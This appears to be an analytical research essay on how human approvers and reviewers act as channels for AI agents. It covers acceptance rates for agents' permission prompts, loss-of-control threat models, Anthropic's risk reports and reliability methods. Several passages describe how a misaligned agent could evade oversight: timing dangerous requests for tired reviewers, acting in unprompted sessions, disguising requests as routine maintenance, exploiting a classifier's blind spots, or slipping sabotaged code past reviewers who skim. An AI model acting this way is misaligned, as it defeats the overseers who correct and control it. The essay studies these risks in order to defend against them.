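The benefit may have been small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Of those with language models, 40% never uploaded an image, so the models had no images to diagnose problems from. People who used the models more were not detectably better at growing cells.

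But the models also made many mistakes. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with language models first requested materials sooner than participants without them, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They concluded that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

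The trial is a poor measure of fidelity because a participant who followed a wrong instruction perfectly would fail, as would one who carried out a correct instruction badly. To separate these cases, one would have to compare the model's advice at each step with what the participant did. Hong and colleagues collected chat logs and laboratory notebooks, so this comparison may be possible for at least some participants.

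If the models' mistakes were the main obstacle, newer models could help beginners much more even if the beginners' manual skills stayed the same, but better advice alone would change less if beginners mainly lacked tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis makes the first explanation more likely than the trial's results alone would suggest, but only a new trial with people doing the lab work could settle the question.

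In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and tasks done on a computer rather than in a laboratory. The models were from about the same period. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The tasks differed in many ways from those in the laboratory, so hands-on work alone doesn't explain the gap between 4.16 and the laboratory figure of 1.42. But we would expect such a gap if models help most when users can submit the model's words as the finished product.

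Even in on-screen tasks, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, although the novices could have copied the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues think their participants didn't make full use of the models' abilities.

### Fidelity depends on the channel

An approved command has a fidelity of one, even if the programmer doesn't understand it. The savers in the pension experiment had a fidelity of about a half. A physical procedure gives people many more chances to make mistakes, and small errors add up.

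A small improvement at each step can more than double a beginner's chance of completing a whole procedure correctly. If a procedure has 20 steps and a beginner does each one correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If better guidance raises the figure for each step to 99%, the chance rises to 82%.

Repeated attempts also make success more likely. If attempts are independent, someone with a 36% chance on each has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in three. This overestimates the chance for people who have misunderstood a step, since they will probably make the same mistake again. Participants in the laboratory trial could try each task as often as they liked, but a patient who takes the wrong dose may not be able to try again.

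Some beginners in the trial were evidently much better than others at this kind of work. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success at the other two core tasks had been unrelated, about four people in the whole trial would have completed all three, but nine did. The expected number is still about four after excluding people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. An average hides these differences in ability, so it is misleading for risks where one capable person is enough to cause harm.

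Low fidelity protects people mainly from harmful plans that take skill to carry out, and some medical instructions take very little. Anyone can follow advice to stay at home and wait, even when they have chest pain and should call an ambulance. An estimate should use a fidelity close to one for advice this simple, regardless of what the Oxford trial found about diagnosis.

Mistakes in following an instruction can also cause harm. If a chatbot correctly suggests 5 millilitres of a medicine and a parent gives a child 50, the formula counts this as a failure to carry out the proposal, even though the child has taken ten times the right dose. Accidents like this need to be counted separately.

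### Newer models and live guidance

Both trials tested models that are now old. One of the laboratory trial's co-authors calls the result a "mid-2025 snapshot" in reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The co-author also points out that such a trial measures the combination of the model and the participants' skill at using it, and many people may be slow to learn that skill.

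The trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was a fixed cost, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. The co-author proposes running trials like this about twice a year. A new trial could include a group whose model monitors the work through a camera and corrects mistakes as they happen. Comparing that group with people who use the same model through text alone would show how much live guidance raises fidelity.

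There are signs that guidance during a task would help non-experts carry it out, although they come from systems that differ a lot from a chatbot. In *WeldAR* (Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues, 2026), 24 beginners learned to weld both from videos and with a headset that displayed guidance during the weld. The headset's feedback on four aspects of their technique helped them when they later worked without it. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes an AI system closer to what a laboratory would need, which follows a researcher's actions through a headset and gives alerts and guidance during the work.

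*Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026) tested three visual aids for inserting a needle into a model of the body. Showing beginners the path made them more accurate but could slow them down, and combining aids brought no consistent extra benefit. Participants often thought colour cues helped even when the cues didn't reliably improve their accuracy.

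## How published threat models count people

AI companies, safety organisations and governments publish threat models, documents that set out how an AI system could cause serious harm and what might stop it. These documents usually count an engineer who reviews a model's code as a safeguard, and the public as the victims if the safeguards fail. They less often count people as routes through which an AI system can do more, although an engineer who merges the code without reading it is one. This affects what gets measured, because evaluators who see the engineer only as a safeguard will check whether she reviews the code, but not how often she approves bad code.

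### Apollo's Loss of Control Playbook

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines degrees of loss of control, in which humans can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. It ranks scenarios by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), so it counts people only as victims. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and Grigorev's deleted course platform would be an example. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

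To prevent loss of control, Stix and colleagues focus on three things outside the model that an organisation can already change, because they think researchers understand too little about which of a model's abilities and inclinations lead to it.

| Factor | Meaning | Recommended steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The intended use and the environment in which the system runs | Decide whether the context is high-stakes, such as the military or AI research; look for failures that could spread to other systems |
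| Affordances | Resources and opportunities for affecting the world | Ask whether the task needs each one; work out every action it would allow and limit it accordingly; allow for manipulated users |
| Permissions | Authorisations to use those affordances | Grant the minimum the task needs; weigh the benefits and risks of less human oversight; allow for manipulated users |

A connection to a customer database is an affordance, and the right to delete rows from it is a permission. An organisation can remove that permission and keep the connection.

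The warning about users is that future, highly advanced systems might manipulate "insufficiently informed" people into granting them more affordances or permissions. This treats people as routes to greater access, but it is too narrow. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had apparently written rules that allow almost any command, and nothing suggests that the agent manipulated them. Better information might not have helped either, since in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security or privacy problems reviewed actions less closely than the others.

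The advice to weigh the risks of less oversight is sensible, but following it requires knowing how much the oversight catches. If reviewers approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, removing the reviewers increases the number that run by about 16%. If they approve 24.2%, as people did with the most detailed prompts tested by Hossain and colleagues, removing them more than quadruples it. Stix and colleagues state that they don't estimate risk quantitatively, and their framework has no place for an approval rate.

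One published threat model includes a concept that could cover default trust. It predicts that society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it, or could get them independently. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a failure without misalignment. Access that a system could get by asking a habitually trusting user belongs in this account as much as access it could get by manipulation, and a malfunctioning system could use that access without any plan.

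### A threat map and a benchmark method

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) is about companies that use AI to build AI. The main worry is that a misaligned system passes its misalignment on to its successors. The map assumes a highly capable system that does AI research and is prone to scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer doesn't share. It covers only "AI-executed pathways", in which the system acts "without human involvement in the execution".

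Limiting the map to AI-executed pathways is a reasonable way to keep it readable, but almost by definition it leaves out what an AI does through people. Suppose a misaligned agent puts a subtle flaw into training code. If the project merges changes automatically once the tests pass, the sabotage is an AI-executed pathway. If an engineer has to click "merge" and does so without looking, the sabotage doesn't count under a strict reading, even though the flaw and its effect are the same. Apollo's description of the map does not estimate how often an engineer would click "merge".

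*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes a way to decide which permissions to remove first. An organisation tests a model on questions that resemble its real work. For each wrong answer, it lists the affordances and permissions the model would need to act on that answer. It then removes those the model wouldn't need to act on the right answer.

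One invented example concerns an assistant at a US intelligence agency. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks it to summarise 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. The assistant could reveal top-secret material by marking those lines unclassified or by summarising them unmarked. Marking them all top secret would also be wrong. In the right answer, the assistant proposes markings, asks a human classifier to confirm or correct them, and leaves the unmarked lines out of the summary. The agency can therefore forbid the assistant to edit the notes or summarise unmarked lines without ruling out the right answer.

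Much of the safety now depends on the human classifier, and Pistillo and colleagues don't quantify that person's behaviour either. Suppose the assistant proposes markings for 1,000 lines and 50 are too low. A classifier who catches nine in ten of these errors lets 5 through, while one who catches as few as Anthropic's testers did lets 43 through. A trained classifier would presumably do much better than the testers, but the agency could check by extending the method, showing its classifiers the model's wrong answers among the right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones they confirm.

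### The overseer as part of the system

The most detailed treatment of people comes from computer security. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, model human oversight as if it were a computer application and look for its weak points. They point out that people debating oversight have mostly asked whether it works, and seldom whether someone could attack it.

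The analysis begins with a data-flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system and the information that passes between them. Users, managers and an external advisory board appear as outside entities, but the overseer appears as a process inside the application, like a piece of software. The AI system sends the overseer information about its operation, and the overseer sends back interventions, such as a correction or a shutdown command. The overseer is the only part of the diagram connected to all the others.

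Dashed lines mark privilege boundaries, where one side has more rights than the other. Ditz and colleagues extend "privilege" to include the right to intervene, so the overseer ranks above the AI system and managers rank above the overseer. The ranking shows what is at stake in an approval, because a lower-ranked party can benefit from the overseer's privileges by getting the overseer to use them.

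Ditz and colleagues then list what needs protection. Besides the usual computer security concerns, such as keeping data confidential, they include four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must understand the AI system, be able to intervene, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. Fatigue can undermine their control over their actions, and poor working conditions can undermine their motivation.

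To find threats, they use STRIDE, a standard checklist named after the initials of six kinds of attack.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example involving oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acts under a false identity | Steals an overseer's login |
| Tampering | Alters data or the system | Poisons training data, so the overseer's understanding of the model is wrong |
| Repudiation | Does something forbidden that nobody can trace | Bribes an overseer, who then alters the logs |
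| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | Intercepts messages between the AI system and the overseer |
| Denial of service | Makes a system unavailable | Floods the overseer's software with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights it shouldn't have | Jailbreaks the AI system so that it can override interventions |

Denial of service is an example of how the method works. In the diagram, overseers depend on software that helps them interpret the AI system's behaviour. If an attacker floods that software until it stops responding, the overseers lose some of their understanding of the system. If they work at a different site from the AI system, an attacker can flood their network so that they can't send a shutdown command. Ditz and colleagues recommend, among other countermeasures, software that monitors the organisation's computers and networks for intrusions.

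The last step of a threat model is to check for anything important that the earlier steps missed. The overseer's attention could be added here, since too many requests can make oversight fail even when every server is running. With the most detailed prompts in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 33 seconds, so one person could answer about 870 requests in an eight-hour day without a break. If agents send 2,000, more than half will go unanswered or the overseer will start to skim. An attacker could cause this deliberately, and a busy team could cause it by accident if it runs too many agents.

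STRIDE starts from an attacker, so it fits default trust poorly. Ditz and colleagues count a scheming AI as a possible attacker, such as one that uses an overseer's stolen login. But the six categories don't clearly cover an overseer who approves an honest mistake out of habit, or a developer who grants a standing permission, even though that permission raises the agent's privileges as surely as an attack would. STRIDE also sorts threats without estimating how likely they are. An organisation could use the diagram to see where it needs an acceptance rate, but it would have to measure that rate itself.

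### Staff and customers in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has made people part of its safety argument since its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). The report treats people who use Claude at work as both a possible route to harm and a way to detect it. One pathway to catastrophe it considered was "Decision Sabotage within Major Governments", which would presumably depend on officials who act on a model's output. The safeguards it listed included "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage", monitoring of pull requests and ways for customers to report problems. Anthropic listed the same three safeguards in its February 2026 risk report and its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

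Informal monitoring may work well against misbehaviour that a model repeats across a company, even if each employee is unlikely to notice it. Only 8.6% of the participants in *Are You Sure?* noticed that an attacker had compromised their agent. But if 50 employees each had that chance of independently noticing the same misbehaviour, at least one would notice it 99% of the time. The 50 would probably share some blind spots, though, and someone would still have to report the misbehaviour. Informal monitoring would also do little against a single act that only one person sees.

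Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more formal argument. According to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic makes eight claims about misalignment. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others concern how likely severe misalignment is and whether safeguards would prevent the harm.

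Anthropic lists reviews of pull requests among its "blocking interventions", alongside restricted workspaces and classifiers. But a review blocks bad code only if the reviewer, whether a person or a model, recognises it and rejects it. We can't take this for granted, because the number of comments per line in AI developers' public repositories has fallen by more than half since early 2024.

Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from customers' use is "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". This makes sense for harms that require access to the company's own training code or models, which customers lack. It is less obvious for harms that occur through customers' own powers. A government department can act on a model's advice in ways no Anthropic engineer can, and there are far more customers than engineers. Whether internal or customer use carries more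 risk depends partly on how readily each group accepts a model's proposals.

The August report also treats people as possible attackers, and gives figures for that risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers. A similar count for misalignment would give the number of people who can approve a model's actions on sensitive systems, and how often they refuse.

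### When limited capability stops being enough

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low in February to low in August. METR staff reviewed that rating in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

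The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

People's willingness to help with a harmful plan matters little if the model can't carry it out. Suppose a misaligned model attempts sabotage 1,000 times and reviewers approve 86% of the attempts. About nine attempts succeed if 1% of the approved ones work, and 430 succeed if half do. The reviewers behave the same way in both cases, but in the second their behaviour is one of the main things that determine the damage.

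Whether a model's capabilities are too limited to be dangerous also depends on the people involved. For its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic looked at capabilities such as secret keeping and "careful and decisive action". A model needs a lot of both to get a flaw past a reviewer who reads every line and asks questions, but much less if the reviewer skims. So if reviewers stop reading, a model that was safe in January because it lacked the skill to deceive them could be dangerous in June without having changed.

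There is good reason to think the capability argument is weakening. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported fast progress in the skills needed for AI research, and growing difficulty in measuring that progress, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Webull reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests of automated research have begun to "saturate", or stop registering improvements, and that the company has become less confident in its own low rating of the risk from automated research. METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

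A model's ability to act through people who trust it may matter most at an intermediate stage, when the model can do serious harm with people's help but can't yet bypass them. A model that could get any access on its own would have little need for anyone's approval.

Outside evaluators could collect the missing numbers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed misalignment risks from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. A future round could ask each company how many of its staff can approve an agent's access to sensitive systems, and how many planted bad requests those staff refuse.

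### Should people count as channels at all?

An estimate that includes what an AI can do through people might count the same capability twice. If an agent can delete a database with its own tools and could also get a programmer to approve the deletion, adding the two routes counts one deletion twice. Double counting also occurs if a test of a model's capabilities already gives it credit for writing requests that people accept. The solution is to count only effects the system couldn't have produced without the person. Sharkey and colleagues' reachable capabilities avoid the first kind of double counting because they form a set, in which "delete the database" appears once however many routes lead to it.

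The rate at which people accept an AI's requests depends on the model, since a more capable one writes more plausible explanations and its harmless requests are more often right. An estimate that combines next year's model with this year's acceptance rate wrongly treats the two as independent, even if it counts people carefully. Researchers would have to measure the rate again for each important new model, as they already do with capabilities.

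People can also refuse, unlike a web browser or a robotic arm. An acceptance rate accounts for refusals, which a threat model would miss if it only listed "the user" as an affordance. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans their agent submits, a much higher rate than for permission prompts.

Still, a rate can understate the effect of a refusal. When a tool fails, the system loses one action, but a person who refuses a suspicious request may also tell the security team, who may stop the same model across the whole company. The four-factor formula counts that refusal as one effect prevented, when it may have prevented hundreds. An estimate for an agent that is caught misbehaving should therefore allow for the loss of all its later actions. If the agent has made an honest mistake, the formula may instead overstate the effect of a refusal, because the agent can rephrase the request and ask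 again.

The objection that matters most in practice is that counting people as channels blames them for other people's design decisions. A programmer who approves her sixtieth unreadable prompt of the day didn't write the prompt or choose how often prompts appear. Ditz and colleagues similarly list time pressure, interface design and unclear responsibilities among the factors that determine whether oversight works.

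Measurement can show whether the product or its users are at fault. Hossain and colleagues more than halved approval of harmful requests by changing the prompt users saw, without choosing more careful users. An acceptance rate describes people using a specific product under specific conditions. If a company publishes one without the wording of its prompts and the number its users see in a day, readers will tend to attribute the result to human nature. The company could then cite the figure as a reason to remove people from the process, or to hold them responsible when something goes wrong, without having tried a better prompt.

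## Combining the measurements into an estimate

No human channel has published figures for all four factors in the bookkeeping formula.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) provide data for estimating fidelity in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the full report of the Oxford trial on medical advice. They searched the conversations for the conditions each chatbot had mentioned. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. Users therefore kept a relevant suggestion about half the time. Even this may overstate the chatbots' influence, because some users would have thought of the condition themselves. The control group, which had no chatbot, named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did.

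| Channel | Who or what was studied | Acceptance rate | Fidelity | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers | 86.4% of dangerous commands | 1 (runs as written) | 60% of reported file damage |
| Standing permissions | Claude Code users | 100% by definition | 1 | 60% of reported file damage |
| Agent-written code | 33,596 pull requests, by Duma and colleagues | Empty (a person helped review 15.9%) | 1 if merged unchanged | Empty |
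| Software packages | Downloads of one test package | Empty | 1 | Empty |
| Account access | 10 million Muse accounts | Empty | 1 (the agent acts itself) | Empty |
| Personal advice | 2,046 UK adults, by Luettgau and colleagues | 75.6% said they followed it (control group: 59.5%) | Empty | Empty |
| Medical advice | 1,298 UK adults, by Bean and colleagues | Empty | About a half, for naming a condition | Empty |
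| Laboratory instructions | 153 novices, by Hong and colleagues | Empty | Empty (5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without) | Empty |

The 60% comes from the 290 public reports of file damage, in which 40% of the cases with a known outcome were permanent losses. Those reports combine cases of manual approval with cases of standing permissions, so the same figure appears in both rows.

The acceptance rates can't be used to rank the channels, because the 86.4% is for commands chosen for being dangerous, while the 75.6% is for advice that was nearly all harmless. For account access, even the requests are only partly known. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was asking for missing credentials, tokens or access. The study doesn't report how often users then supplied them.

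### A thousand dangerous commands

There is enough data on permission prompts for a rough estimate. Suppose Claude Code proposes 1,000 dangerous commands across its users. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, so assume that 250 of the commands run without a prompt. A person sees each of the other 750 and approves 86.4% of them, or 648, which brings the total that run to 898.

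commands that run = 1,000 × [u + (1 − u) × a]

Here u is the share of commands that need no approval, and a is the share of the rest that the reviewer lets through.

If auto mode's classifier, which missed 11% of the testers' commands, replaces the person and the bypass sessions stay as they are, the classifier lets through about 83 of its 750 commands, and about 333 run in total. Three quarters of these come from the bypass sessions, and even a perfect classifier in the other sessions would not stop those 250. Using the classifier in every session would cut the total to 110. Keeping the person as a second check on the 750 commands would stop only about four of the 83 that the classifier lets through.

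This calculation assumes that dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions. If a bypass session contains twice as many as an ordinary one, the unprompted share is 40% instead of 25%. A difference like this is plausible because people tend to supervise complicated work less closely. In Anthropic's data on agents built by its customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The 25% figure is also from before auto mode became the default, and Anthropic has not published a newer one.

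The calculation also assumes that every session outside bypass mode shows a prompt, but many users have allow-rules broad enough to cover almost any command. If such rules let half of the 750 commands skip the prompt, 949 would run instead of 898.

Paid testers stand in for real users, who might be more careful with their own files or more hurried. The estimate also treats the classifier's decisions as final, although Claude sometimes asks the user for approval after a block. If Claude always asked, and the warning made users no more careful than the testers, who approved 85% of the blocked commands, about 902 commands would run. That is slightly more than with no classifier, because the commands the classifier missed would run without the user seeing them.

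The figure of 1,000 is invented because nobody outside the AI companies knows how often agents propose dangerous commands. The software company Gusto told Anthropic that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions. But an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so false alarms alone could explain Gusto's figure.

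### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. The lowest approval rate comes from the most detailed prompt Hossain and colleagues tested, and the highest comes from Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts.

| Reviewer | Input changed | Commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| Person | None (approves 86.4%, 25% unprompted) | 898 |
| Person | Approves 95% | 963 |
| Person | Approves 24.2% | 432 |
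| Person | 10% unprompted | 878 |
| Person | 40% unprompted | 918 |
| Classifier | None (misses 11%, 25% unprompted) | 333 |
| Classifier | Misses 7% | 303 |
| Classifier | Misses 17% | 378 |
| Classifier | 10% unprompted | 199 |
| Classifier | 40% unprompted | 466 |

When a person reviews the commands, the approval rate affects the total much more than the unprompted share does. Ten percentage points on the approval rate change the total by 75 commands, while ten points on the unprompted share change it by only 14, because the reviewer would have approved most of the commands that skip review. With the classifier, ten points on the unprompted share change the total by 89 commands, because a better check stops more of the commands it sees.

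The classifier's miss rate is less certain than it appears in the table. The 7% comes from a pilot in which Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The 17% is Anthropic's figure for an earlier version on 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true rate for that version could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and at 30%, 475 commands would run.

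These totals include damage that people could later undo. If they could undo 60% of it, as in the public reports, 898 commands would leave 359 lasting effects and 333 would leave 133. The ratio between the two arrangements would stay the same unless recovery is harder in one of them. It might be harder in bypass sessions, where the user may be away from the screen.

### Errors that arrive together

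Because one model serves so many people, the 898 commands could all run on a single day instead of over three years. If a popular tool changes and the model gets the new version wrong, thousands of users could see the same wrong command within hours, with the same plausible explanation.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they recruit patients by clinic, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

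design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of people in a group and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The formula follows from the variance of a total. If n independent decisions each have variance v, their total has variance nv. Correlation adds ρv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which makes the variance nv × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Dividing n by the design effect therefore gives the number of independent decisions that would contain as much information about the average. For 1,000 decisions with a correlation of 0.01:

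1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.01) = 1,000 ÷ 10.99 ≈ 91

If people approve 86.4% of 1,000 dangerous commands independently, the total will usually be between 843 and 885. With a correlation of 0.01 between decisions, the expected total is the same, but the spread around it is 3.3 times as wide, so the total will usually be between about 794 and 934.

A small trial can easily miss a correlation this low. Among 50 people the design effect is only 1.5, but among a million users it is about 10,000, so their decisions contain no more information than about 100 independent ones. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* warns that design effects don't transfer easily between settings because they depend on group size.

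The 0.01 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation between people's approvals of an agent's requests. A model also doesn't always make the same mistake. Bean and colleagues describe two users who sent a chatbot very similar messages about the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Correlation could also make the 86.4% itself less precise. The usual margin of about two points treats the 1,053 testers as independent, but people who saw the same command may have reacted to it similarly. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of different commands. If there were ten, and reactions to the same command had a correlation of 0.05, the testers would give about as much precision as 169 independent people, and the margin would be about five points.

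Clustering matters most for recovery. Suppose a company can restore 20 databases a week. If its agents delete ten every week, it can restore them all. If they instead delete 520 in one week and none for the rest of the year, the average is still ten a week, but 500 customers are still waiting at the end of that week. The share of errors reversed in time depends on how many happen at once, so a recovery rate measured on isolated accidents would overstate recovery from a widespread one.

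### The most trusting reviewer

An average also hides differences between reviewers. Suppose three people can approve changes to a project, and they approve 10%, 30% and 86% of harmful requests. Their average is 42%, but the share of harmful requests that the project accepts could be much lower or higher, depending on how it combines their decisions.

If every request goes to the most trusting of the three, the rate is 86%. If an agent can ask each of them in turn until someone agrees, the rate is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.14), or 91%. If all three must agree, it is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.86, or 2.6%. The last two figures assume the three people decide independently. Even if they don't, the rate is at least 86%, the most trusting person's rate, when one approval is enough, and at most 10%, the strictest person's rate, when all three must agree.

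This can happen without the agent planning it, because developers in a hurry send their requests to whichever colleague answers fastest, who may well be the one who reads least. If so, training the most careful reviewers would do little to lower a company's rate. The company would do better to require a strict reviewer's approval for the few actions that could do serious damage, although that reviewer will become a bottleneck if the list of actions grows long.

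### A system that picks its moment

An agent's honest mistakes happen wherever the work leads to them, so its bad requests reach tired and fresh users roughly in proportion to how much each group uses the agent. The average approval rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how many of these requests get through. But a misaligned agent, or an attacker who controls one, could wait until a user is more likely to approve.

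Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% after 50 or more prompts. Waiting until later in a session helps an agent a lot if a single refusal would expose its plan. If the plan needs ten approvals, each from a different person, the chance of getting all ten is 16% at the early rate and 60% at the later one. The agent could do even better by acting only in sessions without prompts.

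An agent could also ask for something that looked like routine maintenance, unlike the clearly dangerous commands the testers saw. In King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information*, the security researcher William Seymour says chatbots are so new that people may be less aware of an ulterior motive. That study was about people who misuse chatbots to collect personal data, but an agent asking for access would benefit from the same lack of suspicion.

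The measured rates may be too low for a system that acts deliberately, but its advantage is limited. It has to guess when its user is inattentive, and it may lose the chance to act by waiting. A request big enough to cause a disaster may look odd however well the system times it. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, although it tests for this.

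The classifier has a different weakness. Anthropic tuned it to catch excessive initiative and honest mistakes because Anthropic had real examples of those. It has an advantage over a person because it receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so the agent can't use explanations to get an action approved. But an agent that learned which kinds of attack the classifier misses could use only those, and we would then learn little from the average miss rate.

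### Methods from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have long estimated the chance of human errors too rare to observe directly. Their method, human reliability analysis, breaks an accident into separate actions and estimates the chance of error in each. For example, suppose an agent proposes deleting a live database in one session in 10,000, users approve 86.4% of such requests, and the backup fails 2% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of permanent loss of about 1.7 in a million sessions. A company could measure each of the three rates, even though no experiment could measure the combined rate directly.

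Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the best-known version, called THERP, in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They considered its probabilities good enough to compare arrangements of equipment and procedures, and for "gross comparisons among plants". Similarly, the estimate for coding agents is more reliable for its comparison (the classifier lets through fewer commands than a person does) than for its specific figures of 333 and 898.

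Multiplying the steps gives too low an answer if they tend to fail together, as the testers and the classifier did. THERP corrects for this with a degree of dependence, d:

chance that the second check fails after the first has failed = d + (1 − d) × k

Here k is the second check's usual failure rate. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) lists the five levels of dependence that analysts use. The table applies them to 1,000 harmful requests that each need approval from two people.

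| Dependence | Approved by two careful reviewers (10% each) | Approved by two people like the testers (86.4% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (d = 0) | 10 | 746 |
| Low (5%) | 15 | 752 |
| Moderate (14.3%) | 23 | 763 |
| High (50%) | 55 | 805 |
| Complete (100%) | 100 | 864 |

Dependence between reviewers matters most when the reviewers are careful. Adding a second careful reviewer cuts the number of harmful approvals to a tenth if the two work independently, but only to about half if they are highly dependent. Adding a second reviewer who approves nearly everything makes little difference in either case.

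Yang and Park also give a formula for estimating dependence from data, which works for the tester study:

d = (m − w × k) ÷ (w × (1 − k))

The classifier missed 116 commands (w), and testers approved 110 of them (m). With k at 0.864, d is about 0.62, between high and complete dependence. Because testers refused only six of the 116, the true value of d could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.85.

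The standard levels of dependence have weak support. Yang and Park note that THERP's creators chose them without a documented basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park's own estimates, from students running a simulated reactor, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Six of these estimates each rest on a single trial in which both actions failed.

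The study used students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator. The wider research programme, at Idaho National Laboratory, tested 36 students and 36 professionals and uses the differences between them to predict performance on full-scale simulators. AI companies could do something similar by showing the same planted commands to paid testers and to developers working on their own projects. If the developers approved 60% of the commands and the testers approved 86%, later studies with testers could correct for the difference, at least for similar commands. Simulated people would be cheaper, but those in the trial by Bean and colleagues were a poor guide to real people.

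### Methods from phishing simulations

Many companies send their staff simulated phishing emails and record who clicks. The staff are using their real accounts and don't know which emails are tests, so the results need less correction than those of a laboratory study. Planting test permission prompts in coding agents would have the same advantage.

The company could also keep harmful requests rare. If 1,000 developers each saw one planted command every three months, the company would have 4,000 results after a year, but each developer would have met only four among thousands of ordinary prompts. Repeated tests of the same person are correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, the 4,000 results would be as informative as about 2,100 independent ones. That is still plenty for measuring a common failure, but even a perfect record can mislead when failures are rare. A team that approves none of 300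 planted commands could still have a true approval rate of 1%.

Phishing simulations often record who reports the message as well as who clicks, and the reports may be more valuable. Suppose a faulty model starts showing the same wrong command to 1,000 people, each with an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of the first 100 reports it is 87%, and a quick response could then protect the other 900. Errors that arrive together are therefore easier to notice, although they are harder to repair. The company would get no such warning from an agent that acted only once, in front of one carefully chosen person.

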